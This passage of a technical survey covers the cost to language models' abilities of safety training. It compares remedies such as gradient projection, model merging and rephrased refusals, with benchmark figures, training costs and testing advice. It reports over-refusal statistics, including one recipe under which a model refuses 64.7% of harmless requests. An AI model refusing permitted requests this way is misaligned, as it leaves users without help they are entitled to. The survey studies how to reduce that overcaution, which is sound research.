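NSPO was the only one of the three methods to do well on both safety and mathematics. BFPO kept the model's mathematical ability but made it only slightly safer, while W-DOOR made it about as safe as NSPO did but halved its MATH score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BFPO preserved ability slightly better than NSPO, averaging 44.2% against 43.0% over seven tests, but it gave harmful answers far more often on SORRY-Bench (29.7% against 16.8%).

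These results don't isolate the effect of projection, because NSPO also uses reinforcement learning and a different source of safety feedback. The small differences also deserve little weight. Niu and colleagues describe their error ranges as variation over three runs, but the range of 1.07 points for Qwen on GSM8K is what we would expect from testing 1,319 problems once, so it may not measure variation between training runs at all.

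Combining remedies can help. When Sun and colleagues removed either the general problems or the projection from SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, a drop of about 12 problems. Its score for recognizing danger in its chain of thought also fell, from 78.0% to 61.9% without the general problems and to 68.7% without the projection. In this experiment, unlike the one with UltraFeedback, general data didn't weaken safety. The general problems had automatically checked rewards and the safety examples had their own rewards, which may be why the two worked well together.

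The same paper compared over-refusal across several safety recipes, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. With RealSafe-R1's recipe, the model averaged 97.1% on safety but refused 64.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With SafeChain, it refused only 2.0% of these requests but scored 59.3% on safety. SAVeR² with harmless requests in its training data had the best balance of the group, scoring 96.1% on safety with a refusal rate of 22.3%.

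Some comparisons can't show which remedy works best because the model forgets too little even without one. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a retention score of 0.92 without any protection, compared with 0.69 for a Gemma model. On Llama, three methods, including a version of LoRA for learning tasks in sequence, scored within one standard deviation of one another. Elastic weight consolidation preserved performance on old tasks well but allowed the least learning of new ones.

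#### Adding a prompt instead of training

A developer could also add safety instructions or examples of refusals to the prompt without changing the weights. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested three such methods on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding examples of refusals reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful answers on one test from 45% to 23%, but also lowered its GSM8K score from 92% to 81%. A prompt is easy to remove, but while in use it can lower ability as much as some kinds of safety training do.

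### Training time and data

Sun and colleagues report these costs for SFT in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, on a cluster of eight A800 chips:

| Training | Time | Input tokens | Extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1h 49m | 3.97 million | 0 |
| SFT, projected | 2h 56m | 4.39 million | 400 |
| SFT, general data | 4h 05m | 25.21 million | 10,000 |

Training with projection took 61% longer than plain SFT, and adding general data made it take 125% longer. The extra 67 minutes for projection hardly matter in a run this small. The slowdown would matter more in a long run on a large model, where storing and applying gradients across many chips is also harder. NSPO's projection, which barely slows training, raised peak memory on Qwen from 69 to 72 gigabytes.

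Merging, LoRA and rephrased refusals need no outside data, though rephrasing requires the model to rewrite every example before training. Testing will probably be more work for most developers. Creating merged models at nine different ratios takes almost no time, but each one needs a full set of safety and ability tests.

Projection also needs examples of the right abilities. When Sun and colleagues used only grade-school mathematics to protect Qwen during SFT, the model scored 60.6% on IFEval, compared with 63.0% when they used examples of helpful and truthful answers.

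### Matching the remedy to the cause

No study seems to have diagnosed the cause of a safety tax and then tested whether the matching remedy works best. The table is therefore a judgement based on separate experiments.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmless questions | Refusal has spread too far | Add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers |
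| The original model gives the safety answers a very low probability | Mismatched training data | Have the model write or rephrase its own refusals |
| The loss shrinks sharply at a lower learning rate | Updates that are too large | Lower the rate or stop sooner |
| An important ability's gradient repeatedly opposes the safety gradient | Gradient conflict | Project the updates, using examples of that ability |
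| Many unrelated abilities decline a little | General drift | Add a KL penalty on varied harmless text |
| A new prompt brings the ability back | Hidden ability | Retrain briefly on that ability, then repeat the safety tests |
| The developer can't repeat the training | Any of these | Merge with the model from just before safety training |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, where researchers changed the safety data and measured both safety and the side effects. Projection also has direct support. The advice on KL penalties and brief retraining is more speculative for refusals because it relies mainly on studies of models that learned code or facts.

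When the loss of ability is very large, it makes sense to check the data and the learning rate before trying projection. Rephrasing DirectRefusal's answers recovered 30 points of s1.1-7B's average ability. The largest average benefit from projection in Sun and colleagues' six comparisons was 8.8 points, but plain training had done less damage in those comparisons. Projection might also work on a loss as large as DirectRefusal's, but these experiments didn't test that.

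#### What to measure

The baseline should be the model from just before safety training, tested with the same prompts and token limits as the finished model. The tests should cover mathematics, code, factual recall, instruction following and free-text answers, in every language that matters to users. Saving the answers as well as the scores lets the developer count refusals, blank answers and unfinished reasoning separately from real mistakes. The developer should repeat any check for gradient conflict after a few training steps.

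One safety test isn't enough. After training on R1-ACT, Xie and colleagues' model gave safe responses 98.4% of the time on average across three tests, but gave harmful answers to 40.0% of the questions in a fourth, BeaverTails. The developer should also test the model on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

To choose between remedies, a developer should first adjust each one until the models resist jailbreaks equally well and refuse similar numbers of harmless requests, then compare the models' other abilities. Each shortlisted remedy needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, because many of the differences in these papers are only a point or two.
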